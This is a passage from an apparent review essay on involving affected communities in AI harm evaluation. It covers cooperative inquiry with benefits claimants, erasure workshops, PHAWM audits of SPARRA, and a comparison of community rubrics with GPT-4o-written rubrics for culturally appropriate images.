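The new measure could also be wrong. Suppose the group flagged 20 in every hundred of X's answers and 8 in every hundred of Y's, and the adviser then checks them. Of X's 20, 15 had correctly told the person that they were not entitled to the money, and the claimants had flagged them because they were sick of being told no. Only 2 of Y's 8 were correct. The true rates of bad advice are then 5% for X and 6% for Y, and X is safer on both harms, however they are weighted.

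The office could get better evidence from outside the rubric by letting some claimants use X and others use Y, then checking whether the X group claimed less of what the law allows. If it did, the claimants' measure would have predicted a real loss that the insult count did not.

### What affected people know

The main argument for involving claimants is that they know things the specialist does not. *Expertise as perspectives in dialogue*, a philosophical defence of "expertise by experience", describes it as expertise that comes from having a particular experience instead of studying an issue. *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, which is about health research, argues that without this expertise researchers miss important information or make wrong assumptions. In the example, the specialist might assume that a polite answer is harmless.

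The health paper also sensibly recommends involving whoever has the most relevant experiential knowledge. Depending on the question, that could be patients, carers, members of the public or health professionals. The same applies to the chatbot. Someone who has claimed one simple payment for years without trouble may know less about bad advice than an adviser who sees five refused claimants a day. One claimant can't be assumed to speak for all claimants.

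Experience also helps more with some steps of measurement than with others. It helps most in finding harms and saying how bad they are, less in deciding whether an answer gets the law right, and hardly at all in deciding how many answers to sample.

Megan Price, who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights, thinks the scientific benefits go further than this. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), she writes that many scientists and AI developers accept that involving affected communities is ethically right but fear it will make the science worse. She and Nathan Matias, who founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, spent two years on a reply. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue that the public can improve five parts of any quantitative evaluation. HRDAG's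 *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* explains the five:

- *Equipoise* is a condition in which people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. The benefits office may believe that the chatbot will help claimants, while the claimants suspect it is there to turn them away. If they agree on the test beforehand, each side has a reason to accept a result it dislikes.
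- *Measurement* goes wrong when researchers count something merely because it is easy to count. Health costs are a poor stand-in for health, for example, because they also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor. The benefits office might likewise count it as a success when people stop phoning after they have used the chatbot. A claimant would point out that people stop phoning when they wrongly believe they have no claim.
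- *Explanation* means working out why a system produces the outputs it does. A claimant might recognise X's advice to part-time workers as a rule that the government abolished years ago, which gives the engineers something to check.
- *Inference* is the step from patterns in data to predictions, and biased data can lead it astray. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union examined the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families for the child welfare system in a Pennsylvania county, and found that it unfairly labelled certain families "high risk". HRDAG says the work taught both organisations the value of involving the public in correcting such bias.
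- *Interpretation* is deciding what the findings mean. The claimants may be able to say why 8% bad advice would do more damage in January, when heating bills arrive, than in June.

These are good reasons to think that participation can help. The point about measurement is the most convincing, because it describes a specific error and how affected people would catch it. But there is less evidence than Price's title suggests. Matias and Price's perspective article reviews earlier work and argues from cases, including an HRDAG-supported project on police complaints in Chicago. Cases in which participation helped don't show how often it helps.

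Most of the five points also support only consulting affected people, which is less than cooperative inquiry asks for. Researchers can learn that falling costs are a bad sign by asking patients and listening to them, without giving them a vote on the final report. Equipoise is the exception, because people have little reason to accept a test's result if someone else could change the rules or drop the awkward findings. Sharing decisions addresses that problem, and asking for advice can't.

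### Agreement, revision and harms nobody notices

A high kappa would be weak evidence for the claimants' rubric, because ten people who have spent months discussing the same examples will have learned each other's habits. The same people also chose the prompts, so the test would miss anything they all overlook.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in workshops lasting only two hours. When shown a finished definition, participants tended to say it looked reasonable. The researchers advise facilitators to let participants describe the harm in their own words first, to encourage disagreement, and to ask directly what is missing. A cooperative group has the advantage of not starting from an expert's definition, but after a few meetings it will have its own draft, which its members may be even less willing to criticise.

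The group therefore needs outsiders to check its work. Claimants who didn't help write the rubric can score a sample of answers and say what the rubric misses, and the adviser can check the law. A second group could also write its own definition from scratch. If both definitions include advice to give up money, the first group probably didn't talk itself into the idea. These checks are compatible with cooperative inquiry as long as the claimants agree to them and help decide what to do about the results.

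Repeated revision also makes it hard to compare models. A benchmark is useful mainly because it treats every model alike, and a group that improves its rubric after every round judges models tested in different rounds by different standards. Say the claimants test model X in March with a rubric that counts as harmful only answers that tell people outright not to claim, and X scores 7%. By June they have extended the rubric to answers that leave out a payment or discourage people from claiming, and they test model Y, which scores 8%. Y looks slightly worse than X, although X would have scored 20% on the June rubric.

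The group can fairly easily keep scores comparable by saving every answer, numbering each version of the rubric, and rescoring the old answers whenever the rubric changes. It publishes comparisons only between scores from the same version. New prompts are harder, because the group has to put them to the old model too, and the developer may have withdrawn it. So the group should settle the prompts early and, where it can, change only the rubric after that.

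The inquiry also has to stop at some point. Reason and Heron say that an inquiry ideally ends when practice has fully answered the initial questions and the four kinds of knowing are consistent with each other, and that groups rarely get that far. An evaluator can't wait for this. The claimants could decide in advance to freeze the rubric after, say, two trial runs in a row that lead to no changes, and to reopen it once a year.

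A third difficulty is that people can't report harm they don't notice. Some harms are too rare for one person to come across. If X insults claimants in 1% of its answers, a claimant who reads thirty answers has a 74% chance of never seeing an insult. Other harms show up only in comparisons between groups. Suppose Y gives bad advice to 6% of people with English names and 10% of people with foreign ones, and ten claimants, five from each group, read thirty answers apiece. They would expect to find 9 bad answers in one half and 15 in the other, but a gap that large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if Y treated everyone alike. They would need about 1,400 answers in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

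Bad advice is hard to notice even when it is common, because a person who believes it has no reason to complain. The carer in the example was grateful for it, and found out that it was wrong only because someone else in the group knew better. This is an argument for cooperative inquiry over interviewing claimants one at a time, but also for having an expert present, in case no one in the group knows better.

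Reason and Heron ran into the same problem in medicine. After a series of inquiries with doctors and complementary therapists, they wanted to know what difference the work made to patients and to costs, which practitioners could not tell from their own experience. They proposed running a medical audit alongside the inquiry to record how patients fared and feed the results back to the group, which could then change what it did. When they wrote in 1995, one general practice was trying this on a small scale, and they had a funding proposal for twelve practices.

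The same arrangement would work for evaluating the chatbot. The claimants suspect that names matter, the specialist runs the same questions thousands of times with different names, and the whole group discusses the results. The claimants need the specialist to run the tests, and the specialist, who can test for any pattern, needs the claimants to suggest which ones are worth testing.

People who are not statisticians can still think about patterns. In one scenario that Nguyen and colleagues discussed with participants, a system kept making the couples in its love stories heterosexual. One participant said it would be erasure if the system still made the same assumption after a hundred prompts. But the scenario had already described the repetition, so the example shows that people can judge a pattern they are told about, which is easier than finding one.

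### What it costs the participants

Nguyen and colleagues paid each participant $75 for a two-hour workshop. If the ten claimants instead go through six inquiry cycles, each with a three-hour meeting and five hours of using the chatbot and keeping a diary, each member gives 48 hours, or 480 in total. Paying them at the same hourly rate would cost $18,000, compared with $750 for a single workshop for the same group.

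A company that trains large language models can easily afford $18,000. The claimants may find it harder to spare 48 hours, especially those with children, illnesses or irregular work, and they are the people whose experience the group most needs. Where benefits depend on income, a claimant who accepts the $1,800 payment may lose some of her benefit, so whoever runs the inquiry has to resolve this before anyone joins.

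Some communities are also tired of being studied. *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a year and a half of work on AI and public safety in Lombardijen, a poor neighbourhood of Rotterdam. Residents had taken part in studies whose results they never saw, and had reported problems that the city did not fix. The researchers call this "drive-by" research, and they think the residents' distrust may be entirely rational, because people with little time and energy learn to stop giving them for nothing in return.

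The researchers therefore helped out before they collected any data, by picking up litter, walking with the neighbourhood watch and baking cakes for local events. Their local contacts told them that residents often cared more about a free lunch, help with their own projects or a chance to influence city policy than about credit on a paper. This evidence is second-hand, and some of the contacts worked for the city. If the contacts were right, co-authorship is a poor way to thank residents, though residents may still care what the paper says about them.

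They have good reason to care, because information about a community can hurt it. Van Iersel and colleagues retell what happened in Moerwijk, another Dutch neighbourhood, where a search of the news turned up repeated stories about a plague of rats. The rats may have been real, but the stories made a bad reputation worse. The claimants' diaries carry a similar risk. If the report mentions that people often ask the chatbot how savings affect their payments, a newspaper could present that as evidence of fraud. A say in what is published would let the claimants explain such a finding before others do. It would also let them withhold embarrassing findings, so outsiders will trust the report more if the group has promised in advance to publish all its scores.

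Research described as participatory can also do harm. McGee, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Community Harm Risk Assessment Review Board and a Reflective Praxis Guide*, collected examples at two conference sessions with researchers, evaluators and others who had worked on such projects. People at the sessions described projects that did not pay participants properly, asked questions that brought back traumatic experiences, recruited people who lacked basic necessities, or required people to hand over data to receive a service. The sessions can't show how common these problems are. McGee and colleagues want a community review board to look for such harms, because university ethics boards follow a medical model and often know little about this kind of research.

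Some of these harms are reasons to give participants more control, since a claimant who helps write the questions can take out one that would upset her. Other harms are reasons to ask less of participants, because even a well-run inquiry takes up their free time.

Testing for harm is also unpleasant work. Nguyen and colleagues read the consent form aloud, warned participants that they would read offensive language, offered breaks, and held a closing session for anyone who was upset. Heron and Reason manage distress mainly to protect the findings, but in an inquiry into insults and lost income, a facilitator would have to look after the claimants first. Any claimant should be able to leave at any time and still be paid.

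Evaluators can limit the burden by saving the full method for the cases that matter most. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, a proposal for health agencies, suggests quick consultation for urgent decisions and longer engagement for systems that have a large impact or will be in use for years. A chatbot that advises millions of people about their income would qualify for longer engagement, but a small update to its wording would not.

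### Input without the final say

The main alternative to full decision-sharing is *instrumental participation*, in which experts use people's input to improve a measure but keep authority over it. Nguyen and colleagues describe their own workshops this way. They borrow the term from *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which combined theories of participation with interviews of 12 AI researchers and practitioners to create a framework for judging how much power a participatory project really gives people. The framework distinguishes the instrumental reason for involving people, that their input leads to better results, from the normative reason, that including them is valuable in itself.

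The term conflates why people take part with how much they decide. An evaluator could give claimants the final say for purely instrumental reasons, believing that this produces the most accurate test, or hold a brief public hearing for purely normative reasons, because people deserve a hearing even if they change nothing. Heron and Reason offer both kinds of reason for sharing every decision. So an evaluator who cares only about accuracy still has to ask whether experts should keep the final say.

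Nguyen and colleagues think it should, at least for work like theirs. Besides the difficulty of scaling up full participation, they point out that more control would give participants more agency but also take more of their time and effort.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that participants' examples needed expert work before anyone could measure with them. The examples were often ambiguous without more context, and ranged from a single phrase to a whole way of telling a story. Participants also missed several kinds of erasure that experts had already listed, though they recognised them when they saw the list. They conclude that participants' examples show what matters to people, and that experts have to fill in the rest. This is a fair description of a two-hour workshop, but a weaker argument about people who have met for six months, because they would have had time to clear up the ambiguities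 and learn to use the experts' list.

Supporters of instrumental participation could also make more of its breadth. The 480 hours that ten claimants spend on a cooperative inquiry would let 240 claimants each attend a two-hour workshop. Those 240 would have a much wider range of benefits, illnesses and family situations, and at least one would probably know of a problem that none of the ten had met. Whether depth or breadth is better depends on the harm. A workshop is likely to be enough to identify an insult, because people recognise insults at once. The carer's bad advice came to light only because she had used the chatbot at home, written down what happened and compared notes with someone in a similar position.

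On the other side, *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, which concerns AI in healthcare, argues that community members should have real authority over the evaluation criteria, the measures of success and the decision to deploy a system. It holds that an evaluation is valid only if they are involved early and continuously. That goes too far, since an adviser with a law book could measure quite accurately how often X misstates the rules without a claimant present. But she might never think to measure this, and she has no special standing to decide how serious the errors are compared with insults.

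*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) argues that participation usually starts after others have defined the problem and the criteria for success, which leaves communities little room to change what a system is for. The benefits office asked which of two models to buy, but the claimants might have preferred to ask whether it should spend the money on human advisers instead. That question would be outside the scope of a workshop on defining bad advice.

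In everyday work, cooperative inquiry and instrumental participation may look much alike. A cooperative group would normally follow the adviser on the law and the specialist on sample sizes, since its members only have to give informed assent. Under instrumental participation, a good evaluator would normally follow the claimants on which harms matter. The approaches differ when the specialist and the claimants disagree. Suppose the specialist wants to drop the measure of bad advice because checking each answer against the law is slow and expensive, but the claimants want to keep it. Under instrumental participation, she can drop it anyway and report that X is safer because its rate of insults is 1% against 4%, whereas in a cooperative inquiry she would need the claimants' assent.

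She might still be right, because an easy measure that evaluators keep using can do more good than a better one they abandon after a month. The claimants' veto therefore makes the evaluation more accurate only if they are right more often than she is in disputes of this kind. The workshops don't settle whether they are, because Nguyen and colleagues produced a definition but built no instrument from it. They also leave open whether participants' input leads to more valid instruments at all.

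## Workshops in which affected people define or audit harms

In six two-hour workshops in New York, Nguyen and colleagues asked 23 members of the public to test an existing definition of erasure. Emily Corvi and colleagues had based the definition on speech act theory, a part of linguistics that studies what people do with words. The theory distinguishes between the words of a remark, the act the speaker performs by saying them, and the effect they have. Someone who says "Bisexuality isn't real" utters three words, denies that a group exists, and may make a bisexual colleague less willing to speak up.

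Corvi and colleagues define speech as erasing a group if it makes people in a social hierarchy seem more alike than they are, in a way that takes power from the group and entrenches the hierarchy. A social hierarchy gives some groups more power, status or resources than others. They list twelve patterns of such speech. Six *equalizing* patterns play down differences in what people need or have suffered, as when a manager refuses to allow time for Muslim prayers because the company never has before. The other six, called *homogenizing* patterns, treat distinct people as the same, deny that a group exists, or exclude it.

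Participants first described their own experiences, defined erasure and wrote down examples. They then labelled 40 statements as erasure, as some other harm or as harmless. The researchers showed them the definition only after the labelling, and the participants finished by discussing longer scenarios. The researchers chose this order after learning in four pilot sessions that showing the definition early confused people and made the labelling feel like a comprehension test.

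In one pilot, participants said judging whether each other's examples counted as erasure "felt bad", so the researchers dropped the exercise. This probably made the workshops more pleasant, but it gave participants fewer chances to tell someone they were wrong. Heron and Reason handled a similar awkwardness by assigning criticism to a devil's advocate, which lets a group keep the criticism.

### What participants confirmed, disputed and added

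Before they saw the definition, participants described erasure as something that affects whole groups and reinforces existing disadvantages. Their own examples covered six of the twelve patterns. One man had said he was Taiwanese, and someone had replied that he was Chinese. Another participant cited a study that blamed poverty on the behaviour of single Black mothers.

Participants accepted the other six patterns when they read them, but this is weaker support because they tended to approve of finished definitions. They also read a simplified one-page handout from which the researchers had removed the terms of speech act theory, so the workshops support the list of patterns better than they support the theory behind it.

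Participants disagreed about who can be erased. They often saw harm but no erasure in the remark "No one has held a white man back", or in a rule keeping straight people out of a place, because neither pushes down a group that is already low in a hierarchy. This reasoning fits the definition of erasure, but the definition doesn't specify which hierarchies count. Some participants also thought it mattered who was speaking. One argued that Google should be accountable for an AI summary in a way it never had to be for a list of search results, because the summary represents the company.

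Participants also questioned whether excluding people is the same as erasing them. The list of patterns includes phrases such as "No [social group] allowed". Participants thought that limiting an event to women excludes men without erasing them. If the event notice adds that trans women should make their own spaces, it becomes erasure, because it implies that trans women are not women. This distinction would affect scores. If a chatbot wrote a notice for a women's support group, a rater who applied the list mechanically would mark it as erasure, contrary to the participants' view.

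The definition's most important gap was that it applies to one utterance at a time. Participants saw erasure in patterns across many outputs, such as love stories in which every couple is heterosexual. One participant worried that if a travel assistant guesses people's tastes from their names, its recommendations could over time push every other kind of restaurant out of the top results.

Scoring outputs one by one would miss such patterns, but researchers have also found this gap without affected people's help. Liu and colleagues' scheme for defining erasure requires a comparison with a better set of answers.

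Participants also described failures to give credit, such as when a company packages mahjong for white buyers and sells it as its own creation. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding such failures to the list. Other participants said that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people by giving others an excuse not to listen to them. The researchers were more hesitant about this proposal because the labels refer to political positions rather than marginalised groups. Their hesitation is reasonable, but participants had no vote on either proposal.

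It is also unclear how far the participants count as affected people. Nguyen and colleagues advertised on flyers, Craigslist and social media for adults with experience of online media or AI. They invited all 57 people who completed a screening survey, and 23 came. Thirteen of them were Asian, 17 were between 25 and 34, and 11 used AI in their work, some as AI researchers or software engineers. The group leaned liberal, which matters because people's politics influence what they call erasure. None identified as Native American, although several of the statements they judged were about Indigenous people. People outside a group can judge such statements sensibly, but not from experience of the harm.

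The study passes none of the five checks for whether affected people shared in the decisions. The researchers chose the topic and the definition, analysed the transcripts and wrote the paper, and each participant came to one session. One researcher, who had helped to write the original definition, took no part in the coding but advised on whether apparent gaps were real. The workshops still revealed important omissions, which suggests that evaluators can improve a definition by consulting people for two hours, without sharing authority over it.

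### Naming harms without testing a system

Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a workshop whose participants had a more direct connection to the harms. The organisers of Queer in AI, a community group for queer people in the field, ran it at an AI conference in 2025. Sixteen queer people attended, most with a background in AI research or policy, and four of them worked on each of four cases:

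- a therapy chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that shows advertisements based on what users confide in it
- a filter that removes sexual images from social media
- the job of labelling hateful text so that developers can train such filters

They used a taxonomy called the 4Cs, which other researchers had designed for risks to children online. *Content* is what a system produces, promotes or removes, and *conduct* is the behaviour it encourages. *Contact* covers the connections it makes or breaks between people, and *contract* covers the terms on which people use it. Each group had 30 minutes to apply these four categories to five stages in a system's life, from defining the problem to evaluation, and to propose remedies. A group that covered all 20 combinations would have had an average of at most 90 seconds for each.

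Despite the hurry, participants identified specific harms. A user who mentions a gambling problem might see advertisements for casinos. Labellers who know little about queer culture might mark a drag performance as harmful but let an equivalent heterosexual one pass, and a filter trained on their labels would repeat the mistake. Participants also thought that, for a young person in a hostile home, using a chatbot may be safer than asking to see a therapist, a benefit that a list of harms would omit.

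These are good ideas for tests, but the workshop participants did not test any systems. The cases were types of system, not actual products. The paper also mixes the participants' points with figures from published studies, so it is hard to tell how much came from them.

All four groups traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. Their agreement is less striking because the worksheet included questions about those stages, such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheet may have led the groups to similar answers.

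They also acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that they did not compare the workshop with an audit by people outside the community. They therefore cannot show that it found harms a technical audit would miss. They say the workshop shows only that participants can find harms that match patterns in the existing literature. But if the harms match the literature, someone had already found them, perhaps by listening to queer people in an earlier study.

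A fair comparison would give the same four cases to auditors who are not queer, allow them the same 30 minutes, and have someone compare the lists without knowing which group wrote each one. Because most of the 16 had technical training as well as experience of the harms, the comparison would also need a group of queer people without that training. Pranav and colleagues suggest testing such a group in future.

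An earlier project came somewhat closer to a comparison. Researchers built IndieLabel, a web tool that lets ordinary people audit Perspective API, widely used software for rating how toxic a comment is. Stanford reported that laypeople who used the tool found the problems that experts had already discovered, as well as others nobody had flagged. This is encouraging, but the experts had not used the same tool on the same task, so the tool may explain part of the result.

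The word *participatory* is also used for much more limited involvement. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) applies it to a survey of 251 students, mostly in science and technology. ChatGPT-4 helped to write 40 short scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis and hiring. Each student read two of them and ticked up to two harms from a fixed list, and ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions. Students who imagine being a misdiagnosed patient, or a company that uses a biased hiring tool, are guessing about someone else's experience. The survey can show which known harms people associate with which kinds of bias, but the students could not add harms to the list.

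### Teachers in Hawaiʻi and the trouble with a correct answer

Public schools in Hawaiʻi have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and their teachers increasingly use AI to prepare lessons. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on Oʻahu. Fifteen had already used AI in their teaching. Participants responded to sample outputs rather than auditing a model, and then sketched tools that would help them check such outputs themselves.

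The educators' main complaints were that AI systems make things up about Hawaiian culture, refer to it superficially, tell history from a Western point of view, show too little of Hawaiʻi's diversity, and treat the culture as a thing of the past. One teacher asked ChatGPT to organise the traditional stories her class was reading, and it confused two stories about the hero Maui. Others said an AI picture of a "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi" looked like the 1980s.

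Some of these complaints would be hard to turn into a score. An evaluator might try to counter erasure by rewarding a model for including Hawaiian people in its pictures. But the educators objected that everyone in the classroom pictures looked Polynesian, and one guessed that about 30% of the children at her school were white. A model could therefore get a better score by producing less accurate pictures.

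Many benchmarks compare a model's answer with a correct one, but educators in one workshop said that interpretations of traditional stories and proverbs differ and that no version is definitive. To decide whether to trust a source, they wanted to know who wrote it and who that person's teacher was. They sketched a tool that would trace this line of teachers. Graders using a rubric based on their view would have to identify whose interpretation the model gave, which ordinary tests of factual accuracy don't require.

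Teachers in Hawaiʻi did not always recognise harms. Most participants found a sample maths puzzle about picking pineapples offensive, because pineapple plantations were part of the islands' colonisation, but some in the second workshop saw no bias in it. Participants in that workshop also had not heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they would have found it hard to notice that an AI picture of one was wrong. A Native Hawaiian participant in another workshop thought that many newly arrived teachers would use such a picture without questioning it.

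If an evaluator took a majority vote among teachers in Hawaiʻi, newcomers could outvote the people who know the culture best. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more demanding auditing tasks to people who have earned the community's trust. This seems right, but someone has to decide who has earned that trust. The workshop groups disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide.

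The educators changed the project. Zhao and colleagues had planned to build a general auditing tool for teachers across Hawaiʻi, but after the workshops they decided that such a tool would oversimplify knowledge that depends on local relationships. The educators wanted to know whether a lesson plan suited their own class, or whether to use AI at all, and they could not learn either from a developer's published scores. They showed little interest in improving AI models for everyone.

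### From naming a harm to measuring it

Participants in Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), a British research project on AI audits by non-experts, went further and tried to write measures themselves. Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* on three two-hour workshops about SPARRA, a system that Scotland's National Health Service uses to predict a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within the next year. The researchers chose 12 people from 96 volunteers, giving priority to members of marginalised groups, and nine came back for the last workshop.

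Participants named harms fairly easily, though not very precisely. The researchers combined these into a list of seven, and the participants rated how likely and how serious each one was. The harm they ranked clearly first was that SPARRA may give inaccurate scores to patients with few resources, who may then get a diagnosis too late. When the researchers asked how to measure this harm, participants found it difficult and took a long time. One proposal was to compare the average SPARRA score of patients with few resources with that of everyone else, and to treat a gap as a sign of a problem.

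An invented example shows the problem with that measure. Suppose 15% of poorer patients and 10% of other patients will have an emergency admission next year. An accurate system would give the two groups average scores of 15% and 10%, and would fail the test. A system that gave both groups an average of 10% would pass, although it would underestimate the risk to poorer patients by a third. The participants were right to look for this harm, but it would be better to compare predictions with actual admissions within each group. A statistician could have made that correction in a few minutes.

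Participants wanted to use income or employment status to identify patients with few resources, but SPARRA's data include neither. An auditor therefore cannot currently use even the corrected measure to check for a harm at the top of the participants' list.

A later PHAWM study, whose participants may overlap with these, had similar results. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes workshops with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents. They considered SPARRA and a prototype that helps psychologists assess the bond between young children and their caregivers. They easily identified possible problems, including some the developers seemed to have missed, but felt daunted by having to measure them. Step-by-step prompts and examples of existing measures helped.

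*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) reports that participants also named impacts missing from current taxonomies of harm. This is better evidence of new harms than the Queer in AI workshop provides, but it is not conclusive, since an experienced auditor might also think of a harm missing from the published lists.

The participants also wanted audits to record benefits as well as the risks and harms the researchers had started with, and they asked for a third option when neither "pass" nor "fail" seemed right. For example, if a high SPARRA score prompts a doctor to call patients in, one may get treatment in time and another may only get a fright. In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, a paper on the project's method, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson use "event" instead of "harm"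 for similar reasons. An event can be good or bad, and auditors judge how likely and how large it is.

The SPARRA participants also said that an existing list of harms would help them. Such a list reminds people of harms they might forget, but it also steers them towards harms that experts already know. Showing the list last, as Nguyen and colleagues do, is a sensible solution.

In February 2026 PHAWM released a free online workbench that organisations can use to run such audits. University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes four stages:

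1. The "audit instigator", such as a hospital or a company, explains the AI system in plain language.
2. The instigator invites people who use the system or whose lives its decisions affect.
3. These participants identify good and bad impacts, create measures for them, and decide whether the system passes or fails by their own criteria.
4. The instigator collects the results and decides what to do about them.

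The third stage gives participants real authority because they choose both the impacts and the measures. But the instigator still decides which system to audit, whom to invite and how to respond to the findings. A hospital could invite only satisfied patients, or receive ten failing grades and change nothing. The announcement describes how an audit should work but gives no results from a completed one, so it is too early to say whether people handle measurement better with the workbench than they did in the workshops.

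### How much the participants decided

The table applies the five checks to the people who took part in each project. "Partly" means they made some of the decision.

| | 1. Question | 2. Measures | 3. Repeated cycles | 4. Interpretation | 5. Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York erasure workshops | No | No | No | No | No |
| Queer in AI workshop | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| ECHO survey | No | No | No | No | No |
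| Hawaiʻi workshops | No | No | No | No | No |
| PHAWM workshops on SPARRA | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| PHAWM workbench, as designed | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |

The Queer in AI participants are marked "partly" for interpretation because they compared the four cases in a closing discussion, but the organisers then classified the harms and wrote the paper. The SPARRA participants' ratings determined which harm the group would try to measure. The participants also drafted measures for that harm, but nobody ran them.

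In two of these projects, affected people had authority as members of the research team. Queer in AI is a community organisation, and its organisers chose the cases and the taxonomy and wrote the report. In the Hawaiʻi study, two of the nine authors are of Native Hawaiian descent, and all nine reviewed the workshop materials and could comment on the findings and the draft. Including affected people as co-authors is a practical way to share decisions, because co-authors have the time and standing to argue about a method. But it favours people with professional training, whose experience may differ from that of a teenager using a therapy chatbot or a teacher who has never heard of auditing.

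Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes a method in which community members help identify which AI system needs an audit, for example after reporting unfair loan refusals. This would meet part of the first check, which most of the workshops fail because researchers picked the systems beforehand.

None of these projects is, or is presented as, a model evaluation run as a full cooperative inquiry, though somebody may have run one elsewhere. They all lack the third check, repeated cycles of use and reflection. The SPARRA group met three times in eight weeks, but its members never tried the system between meetings and could hardly have done so, since doctors, not patients, see the scores. Such cycles are much easier with chatbots. The Hawaiʻi teachers who already plan lessons with AI could keep the outputs that bother them, meet every few weeks to compare them, and revise a rubric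 as they go.

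## Comparisons between community-made measures and other measures

Affected people can name harms in a workshop and sometimes draft measures for them. Testing whether their measures are better than those a researcher or a language model would write means applying two measures to the same thing and deciding which to believe when they differ. There is no independent standard for deciding, for example, whether a picture of a white cane is respectful. Each comparison therefore treats somebody's judgement as correct, and the result depends heavily on whose judgement is used.

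### Rubrics from workshops and rubrics from GPT-4o

Johnson and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They worked with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two neighbouring states in southern India. The researchers wanted to measure whether AI-generated pictures of objects from these people's lives were "culturally appropriate", and left it to the participants to say what that meant. Members of each community on the research team picked two objects per group:

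- a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille by touch
- from Tamil Nadu, the mridangam, a drum used in South Indian classical music, and pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds in rows of pits
- from Kerala, the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the chundan vallam, a long racing boat

In the workshops, a facilitator went through a set of pictures, most of them AI-generated, and asked whether each could represent the object in public, and why. Blind participants heard a description of each picture and could bring a sighted friend or relative. Everyone then listed what a good picture must show. The researchers turned the comments into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, 48 in all, and a picture had to meet every criterion for its object. For example, a guide cane must have white sections and a tip, and must not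 look like a wooden walking stick. Participants explained that most people who use walking sticks are sighted, so a picture that confuses the two fails to show something particular to blind people's lives.

The researchers, rather than the participants, decided to drop criteria that participants disagreed about. For example, participants disagreed about whether a picture of a cane with red reflective tape was suitable, so the rubric does not mention tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out disputed points was a value judgment and could favour a community's dominant views. They describe the workshops as consultation, and the participants' role passes none of the five checks for shared decisions.

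For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the braille notetaker was the worst. It required a screen for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind person and which many notetakers lack. It also required raised dots but did not specify that braille cells are two dots wide and three or four high, so a picture of random bumps would pass. The guide cane rubric required a red band near the bottom. Red tape often signals that the user is both deaf and blind, so an ordinary white cane would fail. The mridangam rubric left out the black circular membrane on each drumhead, which helps give the drum its tone.

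GPT-4o did much better on other objects. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree overlapped substantially with the community's, and its main error was allowing silk as well as cotton. It also described the pallanguzhi board quite accurately, although it required seven pits in each row when boards may have as few as five.

In this comparison, the research team judged the rubrics against its own understanding of each object, which drew on the workshops and on team members' own lives. That favours the community rubrics, since any difference tends to count as GPT-4o's mistake, though the screen on the notetaker is a mistake by almost any standard. A more serious limitation is that the researchers compared only the wording of the rubrics and did not score pictures with GPT-4o's versions, so the comparison does not show how many pictures its errors would have caused them to misjudge. They also used only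 one GPT-4o rubric per object, and the model is now old.

Participants contributed preferences as well as facts. Notetaker devices can have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and blind participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, partly because such pictures support their campaigns for public spending on accessible technology. Even complete information about notetakers would not let a model predict which picture blind people wanted the public to see. But the final rubric accepts both keyboards, so the preference did not affect the scores.

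### Testing the community rubrics

Johnson and colleagues first checked their rubrics against the participants' own verdicts. A researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures, and the results matched the majority's verdict on over 80% of them (18 of the 20 pictures of canes and notetakers, and 53 of the 64 pictures of Indian objects). They treated the majority's verdict as correct, although participants disagreed with one another about a third of the pictures.

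This is a weak test, as the researchers say, because they built the rubrics from the same people's comments on the same pictures. The majority also rejected most of the pictures, so a rubric that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 60 of the 84, or 71%. The mridangam rubric did reject all 16 of its pictures, and it matched the majority on 14. A better test would use new pictures and new participants.

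In the second test, the researchers checked whether an automated judge could apply the rubrics. They generated 300 new pictures with five image models. For each object, the researcher who led the work on its rubric and GPT-4o each labelled the same 50 pictures. They agreed on 78 to 88% of pictures, depending on the object. The last column of the table shows this agreement corrected for chance. Those values are approximate because GPT-4o's results are averages of five runs.

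| Object | Researcher approved | GPT-4o approved | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 0.14 |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 0.40 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Chundan vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0.00 |

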